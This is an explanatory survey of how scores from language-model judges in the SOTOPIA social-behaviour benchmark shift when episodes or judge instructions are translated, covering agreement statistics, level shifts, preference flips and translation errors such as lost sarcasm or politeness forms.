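# How scores for social behaviour change when the interaction or the judge's instructions are translated

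## How social behaviour is scored and which parts get translated

A benchmark of social skill tests language models in a fixed set of everyday situations. Language-model agents (programs in which a model such as GPT-4 decides what a character says and does) act out a conversation, and a judge reads the transcript and scores it. The judge can be a person, but researchers usually use another language model because it is cheaper and faster. Some scores measure results, such as whether a seller got her price. Others measure conduct, including whether a character broke a social norm and whether the two people get on better or worse afterwards.

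SOTOPIA, the best-known benchmark for social behaviour, is in English, as are the instructions for its judge. Scoring conversations in Korean or Arabic therefore requires translating the conversation, the instructions or both. The scores can change as a result, and the cause can't be identified from the change alone. No published study seems to have translated scored conversations of this kind and reported the effect on the scores for norms and relationships. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related work on moral vignettes, surveys of norms, polite word forms and judges of other texts.

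### How an episode runs

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls one complete interaction between two characters an episode. It starts from a scenario that both characters know, such as a man selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person who is interested in it. Each character has a private goal. In this example, the buyer wants to pay $80, the seller wants to get $90, and neither knows the other's figure. Each character also has a profile with a name, age, gender, occupation, personality, moral values and a secret. GPT-4 generated 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which the researchers checked by hand. Five pairs of characters for each scenario make 450 tasks.

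SOTOPIA has five relationship types, which determine how much characters know about each other: family, friend, romantic partner, acquaintance and stranger. Family members, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see only name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing. There is no type for colleagues or for a boss and a subordinate, though Zhou et al. list colleagues among the types that later work could add. This gap is small in English but bigger in a language whose grammar depends on rank and age, because acquaintances can't see each other's age and rank must be inferred from job titles and the story.

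The characters take turns. On each turn a character can speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave, and the episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's output. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0 for the judge and 1 for the agents, so the same task produces a somewhat different conversation on every run.

There are two ways to produce a Korean episode. One is to translate a finished English transcript, which changes the wording but not what the characters do. The other is to give the agents the task in Korean and have them act it out from the start. With the second method, a model may well behave differently than it does in English, so a difference in score can combine a change in behaviour with a change in how the judge reads it.

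### The seven scores

At the end of the episode the judge scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important |
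| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away something private |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost |

Manners are most likely to affect two of these scores, social rules and relationship. Zhou and colleagues define social rules as covering "norms, regulations, institutional arrangements, and rituals", including both laws and plain etiquette, such as not talking loudly in a library. The scale stops at 0 because they regard keeping the rules as a baseline, so a character can lose points for rudeness but cannot earn any for courtesy. The relationship score, where 0 means no change, covers what they call "the fundamental human need for social connection and belonging". The judge first works out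 what the two people were to each other before the episode, then how that changed, and also considers any effect on status or reputation.

The definition of social rules is broader than the text the judge reads. The judge's instructions cover whether the agent "violates any moral rules or laws in their interactions with others" and don't mention manners. Human raters also had worked examples, one of which treats impoliteness as a minor breach with a small deduction, while another reserves −10 for a felony. GPT-4's instructions contain neither example, so the deduction for a rude remark depends on how the model interprets "moral rules". A translator choosing a Korean phrase for "moral rules" may well resolve that ambiguity without noticing.

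To score believability, the judge also has to check whether the agent is being overly polite for the context. A translation that adds deference could therefore lower the believability score too.

The overall score is the plain mean of the seven, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, state in their follow-up work on training social agents:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} S_d$$

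The overall score is the average of the seven dimensions, without rescaling. Each dimension has a ten-point range, so a one-point change on any of them moves the overall score by 1/7 (about 0.14), and no single dimension can move it by more than 10/7 (about 1.43). The overall score can range from −30/7 (about −4.3) to 40/7 (about 5.7).

The framework is still in use. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all seven scores for thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra, with Qwen3.8-Max as judge. In the paper's coordination tasks, the researchers could check whether the two characters had agreed on a workable plan, and 36% of the conversations with a goal score of 8 or more failed the check. A high score can reflect how well a conversation reads, which translation alters.

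### How far a model judge agrees with people

All of this assumes that the judge's scores are meaningful in English. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had people rate 222 episodes, with two raters for each, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's. The figures below are from 2023 and cover one version of GPT-4, so current judges may do better or worse. The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

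| | Correlation, models acting | Correlation, people acting | GPT-4 agents' average, GPT-4 judging | GPT-4 agents' average, people judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 7.62 | 7.30 |

Relationship comes out passably. GPT-4's averages are close to people's, and its scores follow theirs moderately well. Social rules is a weak spot. The correlation is low, and GPT-4 was much more lenient: people took off about five times as many points from the GPT-4 agents, and six to seven times as many from agents running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. (The two sets of averages do not cover exactly the same episodes, so these ratios are rough.)

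The human raters did not agree perfectly among themselves either. Zhou and colleagues sorted the ratings into five equal bins and computed a chance-corrected agreement, Randolph's kappa, which came to 0.746 for social rules and 0.161 for relationship. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}$$

where P is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same bin. Solving for P gives about 80% for social rules and only about 33% for relationship. The same table also has a pairwise agreement rate of 94.9% for relationship, which can only be a looser measure; presumably the raters seldom landed far apart, but often not in the same bin.

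Agreement on the social-rules score does not show that rule-breaking is easy to judge, because most characters break no rule and everyone gives them a 0. This version of kappa does not discount agreement that arises because one answer is so common. Scores in more recent work also cluster at or near 0. In *SocialGym* (2026), a test in which models play games with and against each other, the judge scored 4,588 episodes and the social-rules score was 0 almost everywhere, since deception within a game did not count as a violation. *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge SOTOPIA episodes from fifteen combinations of model and method, and the average social-rules scores all fell between −0.07 and −0.23. The relationship scores, at 3.14 to 3.60, had more room to rise or fall.

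In English, the social-rules score barely separates one agent from another. If an episode scores 0 in English, the highest possible score, translation can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. The average over many such episodes will therefore tend to drop, even if translation changes the judge's reading at random.

The judge's error also varies with the agent being scored, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained agent 5.71 for goal completion, while people gave it 4.29. For an agent running on GPT-4 itself, the scores were 5.89 and 5.25. The overestimate was more than twice as large for the trained agent, even though the tasks and language were the same. There is no particular reason to expect it to stay the same when the language changes, and Zhou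 and colleagues list a preference for native speakers among the known biases of model judges.

### The parts of a judge call that have a language

Translating the benchmark involves several operations, because one request to a judge contains different kinds of text. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) print the whole request in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*. They use DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, with the 2023 criteria word for word. The judge receives a single message containing the history of the episode, a short request to evaluate the participants, and a description of the required answer format, which includes the criteria. It returns a written justification and a whole number for each character on each dimension.

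Six parts of this exchange are in some language or other:

- the transcript, including the descriptions of gestures and actions
- the background, meaning the scenario, both profiles and both private goals, all of which the judge can see although the characters could not
- the criteria, which set out what counts under each dimension
- the scale labels, which fix what the numbers mean, for instance that a negative relationship score stands for harm
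- the judge's written reasoning
- the reply itself, with its field names and its numbers

An episode includes both the transcript and the background. It is easy to translate the transcript and forget the background, so the judge may read, for example, an argument in Korean but the speakers' ages and job titles in English.

The judge's instructions include the criteria and the scale labels, and their wording can matter a good deal even without translation. Zhou and colleagues added a verbal description for each range of the scale, for example that −5 to −3 on relationship means a significant decline. The correlation with human raters on relationship hardly changed, from 0.56 to 0.57. On social rules, their table shows it falling from 0.33 to −0.59, but this may be a misprint, since their text calls the overall result only slightly worse. When a reply did not fit the required form, Gong and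 colleagues sometimes added a clarifying sentence to the request, and they disclose even that as a change to the prompt. By that standard, a full translation of the instructions is a very large change.

A judge given Korean instructions may write its reasoning in Korean or English unless the instructions specify which. A language model generates text in order, so if the justification comes before the score, the language of the justification could affect the score. The field names usually have to stay in English because the software that collects the scores searches for them, so even a "fully translated" call tends to contain some English. The numbers are written the same way in every language, but the behaviour a judge scores as −4 may differ between languages.

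If one sets the output aside and treats the episode and the instructions as one block each, there are four combinations:

| | Instructions in English | Instructions in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Episode in English | The benchmark as published | Only the instructions translated |
| Episode in Korean | Only the episode translated | Both translated |

A researcher who compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one learns how much the score changed in total, but not which translation changed it. Filling in all four cells (a crossed design) lets the researcher estimate the effect of each translation.

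### A staff dinner in Seoul

For example, a junior employee at an after-work dinner with colleagues in Seoul might want a senior colleague to admit responsibility for a missed deadline, while the senior wants to keep the evening pleasant and avoid the subject. Partway through their argument, the junior drops the polite verb endings that a Korean speaker would normally use towards a senior. The junior insults nobody, and what the junior says about the deadline is reasonable. English has no such endings, so in English the same lines might look like an ordinary disagreement between two people at work.

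Now suppose that the judge gives the junior a social-rules score of −1 when the episode is in English and −4 when it is in Korean, and a relationship score of 2 in English and 0 in Korean. These are invented numbers. Let the other five scores be the same in both languages: 7 for goal completion, 9 for believability, 4 for knowledge, and 0 for both secret and financial benefits. The seven scores then add up to 21 in English and 16 in Korean, so the overall score is 3.00 in one language and about 2.29 in the other. The other five scores cancel out of the difference, and it would be the same whatever they were:

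$$\Delta\,\text{Overall} = \frac{(-4 - (-1)) + (0 - 2)}{7} = -\frac{5}{7} \approx -0.71$$

This is a large drop by the standards of the benchmark. In the original paper, human judges gave the GPT-4 agents an average of 2.81 overall and the GPT-3.5 agents 2.18, a gap of 0.63. Those averages cover many episodes, and the dinner is only one. But if one episode in ten fell by this much and the rest stayed the same, the average would still drop by 0.07, which is more than the 0.05 by which Dai and colleagues' method leads its nearest rival on one of their two models (3.80 against 3.75). If researchers ran one agent in English and another in Korean, the difference in language could change which one scored higher.

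The −4 itself may or may not be fair. On the scale that the human raters learned, impoliteness costs a point or so and a felony costs ten, which makes −4 look harsh for a few verb endings. Whether a Korean rater would think so is another matter. A gap like this one could come from any of the following, or from several at once:

- The judge may simply be inconsistent from one reading to the next; Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, note that a model's goal scores can vary even for nearly identical dialogues.
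- The translator may have made a line sharper or milder than it was, where a better rendering would have kept its force.
- The politeness marking may have vanished on the way into English, or appeared on the way into Korean, because the two languages express deference by different means.
- People in Seoul may really expect more deference from a junior employee at a staff dinner than people in an English-speaking office would, so that both scores are right for their own setting.
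- The judge may score more severely, or use a different stretch of the scale, whenever the episode or the instructions are in Korean, whatever the characters did.

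## What counts as a change in the score

A researcher has to decide what counts as a change in the score before looking for its cause. If a judge scores every episode half a point higher in Korean than in English, the average rises but the ranking of the agents stays the same. If it scores half of the episodes a point higher and the other half a point lower, the ranking may change substantially even though the average does not. Work on multilingual judges tends to call both of these "inconsistency", although they cause different problems and need different remedies.

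### Four meanings of a stable score

A score can be stable across languages in at least four senses.

- The level is the same if the judge's average over a set of episodes does not depend on the language. A change that moves all scores up or down together is a level shift.
- The order is the same if, of any two episodes or agents, the same one scores higher in both languages. Where this fails, there is an order change.
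- The decision is the same if the same episodes clear a fixed threshold. Researchers make decisions like this when, for example, they keep only highly rated conversations as training data.
- The judgments agree beyond chance if the judge puts the same episode in the same category more often than it would by handing out its categories at random.

One kind of change can occur without another. The table below illustrates this with invented average relationship scores for five agents, a constant shift of 0.5 in Korean, and a threshold of 2.

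| Agent | English | Korean | Passes in English | Passes in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 3.4 | yes | yes |
| B | 2.4 | 2.9 | yes | yes |
| C | 1.8 | 2.3 | no | yes |
| D | 1.6 | 2.1 | no | yes |
| E | 0.9 | 1.4 | no | no |

All ten pairs of agents keep their order, so a leaderboard that runs every agent in the same language would rank them the same way in English or Korean. But two agents pass in English and four in Korean. Mixing languages would also distort the comparison between agents, since C in Korean (2.3) would nearly match B in English (2.4).

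Fleiss' kappa is the usual measure of agreement beyond chance when there are more than two raters. In multilingual work, each language counts as a rater. For N items, each judged in n languages, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of languages in which item i landed in category j, and $p_j$ the share of all judgments that fall in category j. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad \bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

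In words, $\bar P$ is the share of language pairs that agree, averaged over items, and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if the judge assigned its categories at random in the proportions it actually uses. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. (The version that SOTOPIA's human ratings came with, Randolph's, takes chance to be one divided by the number of categories.)

The two pass/fail decisions match for three of the five agents above, so $\bar P$ is 0.6. Six of the ten decisions are passes, so $P_e$ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. That is close to chance, even though the agents' order hasn't changed. A low kappa therefore can't show whether the level of the scores or the order of the agents has changed. This kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on the social-rules scale, a difference between −1 in one language and −2 in another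 counts as much as one between 0 and −10.

The social-rules score cannot go above 0, so a judge that is more lenient in Korean can raise the scores only of episodes where it detects a violation. Clean episodes stay at 0 while rude ones move closer to it, which narrows the gap between them rather than shifting all scores by the same amount.

### Repeat noise

Repeat noise is the variation in scores when the same judge scores the same text in the same language more than once. It does not include the variation from acting an episode out again, which changes the text. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces repeat noise but doesn't always remove it, particularly in models that run on a provider's servers.

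One way to keep the pieces apart is to write the score of episode i in language l, on reading r, as a sum:

$$S_{i,l,r} = q_i + b_l + c_{i,l} + e_{i,l,r}$$

Here $q_i$ is the score the episode would get if language played no role, $b_l$ is the level shift, $c_{i,l}$ is the extra effect of the language on this episode, and $e_{i,l,r}$ is repeat noise. Order changes come from $c$. With only one reading per language, $c$ and $e$ cannot be separated, so noise cannot be distinguished from an order change.

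Suppose that repeated readings have a standard deviation of one point (another invented figure). The difference between one English reading and one Korean reading then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, even if language has no effect. The fall in the relationship score from 2 to 0 in the Seoul dinner would not be unusual. Over 100 such episodes, however, the standard error of the average difference is only 0.14 points, so a level shift of 0.5 would be easy to detect.

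Noise therefore does the most harm to claims about order and agreement. Over many episodes it averages out of a level shift, but it still changes some preferences and lowers kappa. Researchers can account for this with little extra work by scoring each text at least twice in each language, then comparing how often two English readings disagree with how often an English and a Korean reading disagree. They can attribute only the extra disagreement between the English and Korean readings to language.

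### Level shifts in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured level shifts directly in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. (The first author is not the Zhou of SOTOPIA.) They used RewardBench and a human translation of it into 22 other languages. RewardBench is a collection of instructions, each with a better and a worse answer. Eight evaluators scored the worse answers. Four were language models that gave a whole number from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which output a single number for an answer and are mainly used to train other models.

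All eight models' scores depended on the language. The four prompted judges gave Hindi an average of 3.71 and Italian 3.20, with English near the bottom at 3.25. The reward models showed a similar pattern, scoring languages higher when there was less text in them on the web (rank correlation −0.81). Languages with less training data got higher scores, although models generally perform worse in them.

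Korean and Japanese both averaged 3.46, or 0.21 more than English. That average hides a good deal. Taking the mean of the published figures over the four categories of task gives the following for Korean, with differences computed before rounding:

| Judge | English | Korean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 4.03 | +0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.97 | 3.35 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.28 | 3.75 | +0.47 |
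| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.69 | −0.22 |

M-Prometheus, the only one of the four trained specifically for multilingual judging, scored Korean more harshly than English in every category. Scores from two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points between languages, so the effect did not shrink. On safety questions, Korean was among the three languages GPT-4.1-mini scored most strictly. Nearly every judge scores Hindi and Hebrew generously, but whether Korean is scored generously or harshly depends on the judge, so a correction worked out for one judge could make another's scores worse.

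Researchers usually validate judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer scores at least as high as the worse one. This check misses a constant shift in scores because the shift cancels out of every comparison. Zhou and colleagues found average accuracies between 80% and 91% for their evaluators. They then set one threshold for all languages at the median score and counted how many answers passed. For the reward models, pass rates in the most and least accepted languages differed by up to 43 percentage points. For the two newer judges, the difference was between 14 and 33 points.

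In one example, a reward model scored two answers to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in English and in Ukrainian. In both languages, it correctly ranked the answer that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it. But it gave the answer that accepted the premise −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the threshold.

To measure how much of this is a pure level shift, the researchers adjusted the reward models' scores by subtracting the difference between each language's average and the overall average. The acceptance gap fell from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average, so about a third of it remained. Part of the remainder comes from the spread of the scores, which was widest in English. Once the averages were equal, 18.8% of the variation in scores was specific to a particular answer in a particular language. A reward model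 should return practically the same number each time it scores the same text, so little of this variation can be repeat noise, though some may come from the translations. In the terms used above, $b$ is large and $c$ is smaller but real. Subtracting a constant for each language would fix most threshold decisions, but the rest would need another remedy, such as training the evaluators to agree across languages.

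Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about social scores. The prompted judges read their instructions in the same language as the answer, so the shifts in their scores combine the effects of translating the content and translating the instructions. The reward models had no instructions and their scores also shifted, so translating the content is enough to change some evaluators' scores. The judges' instructions also asked for an absolute quality score from 1 to 5 without giving any criteria, which leaves more room for the standard to vary by language than SOTOPIA's definitions do.

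The averages also come only from the worse answers. An evaluator that misses mistakes in Hindi would score those answers higher without being more generous to good ones. The difference matters for a social-rules score because a judge that misses a rude verb ending takes off no points and so appears lenient.

#### Is it uncertainty?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of what good writing looks like in a language holds answers to a lower standard. They measured uncertainty by how surprising the underlying model found each answer:

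$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

The $t_j$ are tokens, the word pieces a model splits text into, and $c$ is the instruction. The sum is larger when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens. The reward models did give higher scores to languages with more surprising answers. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the models combined and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models.

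This sum probably doesn't measure uncertainty very well. Surprise per token was nearly the same in every language, so the total mostly depends on the number of tokens, and a model's tokenizer splits Hebrew into far more tokens than English. The printed values per token are also odd. They are around 33 for a Llama model with about 128,000 possible tokens, but giving every token equal probability would produce a value of only about 12.

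A measure that doesn't use token probabilities provides better support. For two of the prompted judges, the researchers sampled five judgments of each answer and recorded how much the judgments differed. Languages with more disagreement tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. If a judge's repeated judgments vary more in some languages than in others, measuring repeat noise in English alone is not enough.

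Even so, uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to more surprising answers in ordinary chat, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. After the researchers accounted for how surprising the answers were, the language still helped predict the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and task category.

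### How often a judge agrees with itself

Measuring agreement leads to different conclusions than comparing averages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models on parallel texts from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. The models had to decide whether an answer was correct or grade it from 1 to 5. Only the content changed language, while the instructions stayed in English.

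The paper's headline figure is an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, but the plain averages of the values in its results table are lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no decisions and 0.17 for grades. These averages were 0.30 and 0.22, respectively, for the task closest to a social episode, which was judging replies in everyday dialogues in English, Italian, Chinese and German.

These values are low partly because of the test. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, because parallel wrong ones are hard to find. A good judge therefore marks nearly every answer correct, which puts $P_e$ close to 1, and a few stray judgments then lower kappa sharply. On reading-comprehension questions, GPT-3.5 judged 97.7% of the answers correct and had a kappa of 0.14. The formula implies that its judgments in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the table, 0.54, on summaries,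 even though its judgments in two languages agreed only about 79% of the time.

The social-rules score has the same weakness, since most episodes get a 0. Kappa would probably be poor whether or not anything was wrong, and raw agreement would look excellent for the same reason. A study would learn more by taking the episodes that the judge penalised in at least one language and counting how many it also penalised in the others.

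A newer study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), reports far better values. Three judges checked answers to 311 exam questions in 23 languages. One was Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of decisions instead of text.

| Judge | Same decision as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

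0.3 is therefore not a fair figure for the current state of multilingual judging in general. Better models surely account for some of the improvement. Each question also came with one correct and one wrong answer, so "yes" and "no" were about equally common and an imbalance between them did not lower kappa.

The direction of a language effect again depends on the judge. In lower-resource languages, Jev mostly erred by accepting false answers that it had rejected in English, which fits the higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of correct answers.

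High agreement on exam answers is weak evidence that a relationship score would be steady, because an exam question has one right answer, while the effect of a remark on a friendship is partly a matter of opinion. When the same three judges rated the quality of responses in 47 language varieties on a scale of 1 to 5, their rank correlation with human ratings was only about 0.3, including for GPT-6.1. Liu and colleagues could not test the consistency of these ratings because the responses were not translations of one another.

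### Changed preferences and the order of the answers

Changes in ranking are easiest to see when a judge picks the better of two answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) took 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better, and used GPT-4.1-mini to translate them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges compared each pair in each version, with the answers presented in both orders. Yin counted a flip when a judge's choice differed from its choice in English with the answers in the same order.

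Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the choices flipped. On its own, this looks like a substantial effect of language. But Yin also recorded how often a judge changed its mind within English when the two answers merely swapped places:

| Judge | Flips, English to Chinese | Flips, English to mixed text | Flips within English when answers swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
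| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

The columns are nearly alike, with averages of 12.7%, 12.0% and 12.1%, and the judges that react most to Chinese also react most to the order of the answers. A likely reason is that some pairs are so close that almost any disturbance can change the decision.

Swapping the answers changes the input, so it is not a plain repeat. Yin ran every judge at temperature 0 and does not report running any unchanged prompt more than once, so the repeat noise is unknown. It might be 1%, in which case the changed text caused nearly all the flips, or it might be much higher.

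However, more of the flips went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so they are not pure noise. If judging the Chinese version were like judging the English version a second time, the two kinds of change should roughly balance. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the right answer in 77.9% of cases in English and 71.7% in Chinese, and 14.1% of its judgments changed between right and wrong, so about 10% went from right to wrong and about 4% the other way. All four judges were less accurate in both altered versions, by 3.0 to 6.2 points on strict accuracy, and every difference was statistically significant.

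Some of that loss may come from the translations, because a model produced them and nobody checked the meaning of each pair by hand. Excluding 19 items with obvious warning signs, such as missing numbers, lowered the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

A simple preference for English does not explain the loss either. Yin also had the four judges compare the better English answer with its Chinese translation. They called it a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and when they chose, each picked the Chinese version more often.

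Some models have since become less sensitive to position, which makes the comparison harder to apply to newer judges. Liu and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed GPT-6.1's choice in 5.4% of pairs and Qwen3.8-27B's in 23.4%. A 12% language effect would stand out in a judge like GPT-6.1 but could easily be missed in one like Qwen.

### Rankings of models from judged dialogues

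Benchmarks usually rank agents by their average score over many conversations, which removes much of the noise in single judgments. Chung and Freienthal (2026) studied such rankings in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, related languages with rich systems of word endings. The settings (industry, type of problem, length and so on) came from the same lists in each language. GPT-5-mini judged 100 dialogues from each model in each language.

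The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order in both languages, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so one reversed pair gives (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87.

For grammar, readability and fluency, the ranking of the six models by average score on each dimension is the same in all three languages, apart from one tie. But the scores themselves differ a lot between languages. Mixtral, for example, averaged 1.63 for grammar in Estonian, 2.32 in Finnish and 2.36 in Hungarian.

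The paper's main claim is that rankings for coherence, which concerns whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, broke down between some of the languages, with tau near zero or negative. This would be worrying for social scores, which also depend on the whole conversation. But the claim does not fit the published averages, which give only about one reversal out of 15 for each pair of languages, and a tau of 0.8 or more. The paper also reports a breakdown between Finnish and Hungarian in the main text but describes that pair as stable in an appendix. Until somebody recomputes the figures, it is safer to treat the coherence result as open.

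The ranking did change considerably on label recovery, where the judge tries to guess the settings behind a dialogue, such as the industry or the customer's problem. Based on the published averages, roughly six of the 15 pairs switched order between any two languages.

The judge may not be the cause of the changed levels or the scrambled ranking. The six models wrote new dialogues in each language instead of translating one set, so a model may write worse Estonian than Finnish. The same problem arises when agents act out a SOTOPIA task in Korean from the start. Three native Estonian speakers read a sample of the dialogues and found them mostly logical but often too formal, with phrases that sounded as if they came from English. An agent can therefore use the wrong register even without a translator. Chung and Freienthal did not score politeness and describe it as unexplored.

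In their English results, every model averaged between 2.90 and 2.99 for coherence on a scale that ends at 3, so there is little difference to rank them by. The social-rules averages in SOTOPIA are just as close to the top of their scale. With averages this close to the maximum, a handful of episodes could change the order of the models, and finding the same order after translation would be weak evidence of stability.

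### The missing direct test

No published study of translated and scored social episodes seems to exist, and there is little related research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mention model judges, only 33 use them in multilingual or low-resource settings. The judges in those papers rate translations, summaries, answers to questions, the safety of replies and a few other things, but the survey lists no task in which they rate how two characters treat each other. Its search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive, so it could have missed such a study. The shifts of about half a point and the flip rates of 11% to 14% come from judging answers to instructions, and nobody has yet measured the corresponding figures for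 a relationship score.

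## Errors and shifts introduced by the translation

In the Seoul dinner, the junior employee's social-rules score was −1 in English and −4 in Korean. Perhaps the translator made a line harsher than the original. A researcher can check this by asking whether a better Korean translation would remove the difference. If so, the difference is a translation artefact. Any gap that remains even with the best possible translation has another cause, such as a politeness form that one of the languages lacks.

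The test only works if someone judges which rendering is better without seeing the scores. If a researcher keeps ordering new Korean versions until one scores −1, the result shows very little, because with enough versions one would probably get that score by chance. A usable standard is that native readers of the translation should understand the same facts and intentions as readers of the original, and get the same impression of how the speaker treats the other person.

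### Five errors in dialogue

The lines in the table are invented. The last two columns contain reasoned predictions of how a competent judge would respond to the faulty translation, not measurements. For social rules, a "higher" score means one closer to 0.

| Error | Original line | Faulty rendering | Social rules | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal idiom | "Break a leg!" to a friend before a show | A wish that the friend gets hurt | Lower | Lower |
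| Sarcasm made sincere | "So glad you could join us" to someone an hour late | A warm welcome | Higher | Higher |
| Indirect refusal made explicit | "That might be a little difficult" | "No, I won't do it" | Same or slightly lower | Lower |
| Wrong subject | "Missed the deadline", meaning "I missed it" | "You missed the deadline" | Same or slightly lower | Lower |
| Rude line softened | "Shut up and listen" | "Please hear me out" | Higher | Higher |

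Mistranslating an idiom can raise or lower the score, depending on the phrase. In Chinese, telling a man he is wearing a green hat means that his wife is cheating on him. A literal translation turns the taunt into a remark about clothes, and the score rises. Such errors are common in figurative language. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, checked 900 translations from nine systems, and the best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. R'baiti et al. (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, found GPT-4.1 too literal in 43 of 100 sampled translations. Newer models may do better, and ordinary dialogue has fewer idioms than these test sets. But automatic quality checks may miss the errors that remain, because most such checks rate literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones, according to *The Lay of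 the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026).

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) reports a case in which translation lost the speaker's sarcasm. A superior uses a sarcastic line in Bengali to put pressure on a subordinate. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the line into Korean with polite endings, which made it read as a genuine question.

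A literal translation can also misrepresent an indirect refusal. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes a Japanese employee who is asked "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" and replies "It is possible" to signal hesitation. Translated literally, the reply sounds like a yes. If the report then doesn't arrive, a judge reading the English version sees a broken promise, so the relationship score may fall here too.

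Omitted subjects are a particular risk in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whose speakers often leave out pronouns that the listener can infer. How well language models handle this in Chinese is still largely unexplored, according to *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026). Suppose the senior colleague at the dinner finally says "missed the deadline" about himself. A translation that adds "I" keeps the admission that the junior wanted, but one that adds "you" turns it into an accusation and changes the junior's goal score as well as the relationship scores. When translating in the other direction, even correct pronouns might lead a judge to lower the believability score. *BaatCheet* (2026), which presents a collection of translated dialogue in Indian languages, notes that formal translations add explicit pronouns and sound robotic in casual talk.

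Because some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, the average can hide them. Suppose ten of 100 episodes score −2 on social rules and the rest score 0, for an average of −0.20. In translation, softened wording raises five of the ten to 0, while literal idioms and similar errors lower ten of the other episodes from 0 to −1. The average is still −0.20, but nobody was rude in the original version of ten of the 15 episodes that now lose points.

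### Why a smoother translation can be worse

When a translator tidies up a clumsy or irritable sentence in a benchmark of social behaviour, the result changes because the judge is scoring the rudeness. The same edit may be helpful in a business letter.

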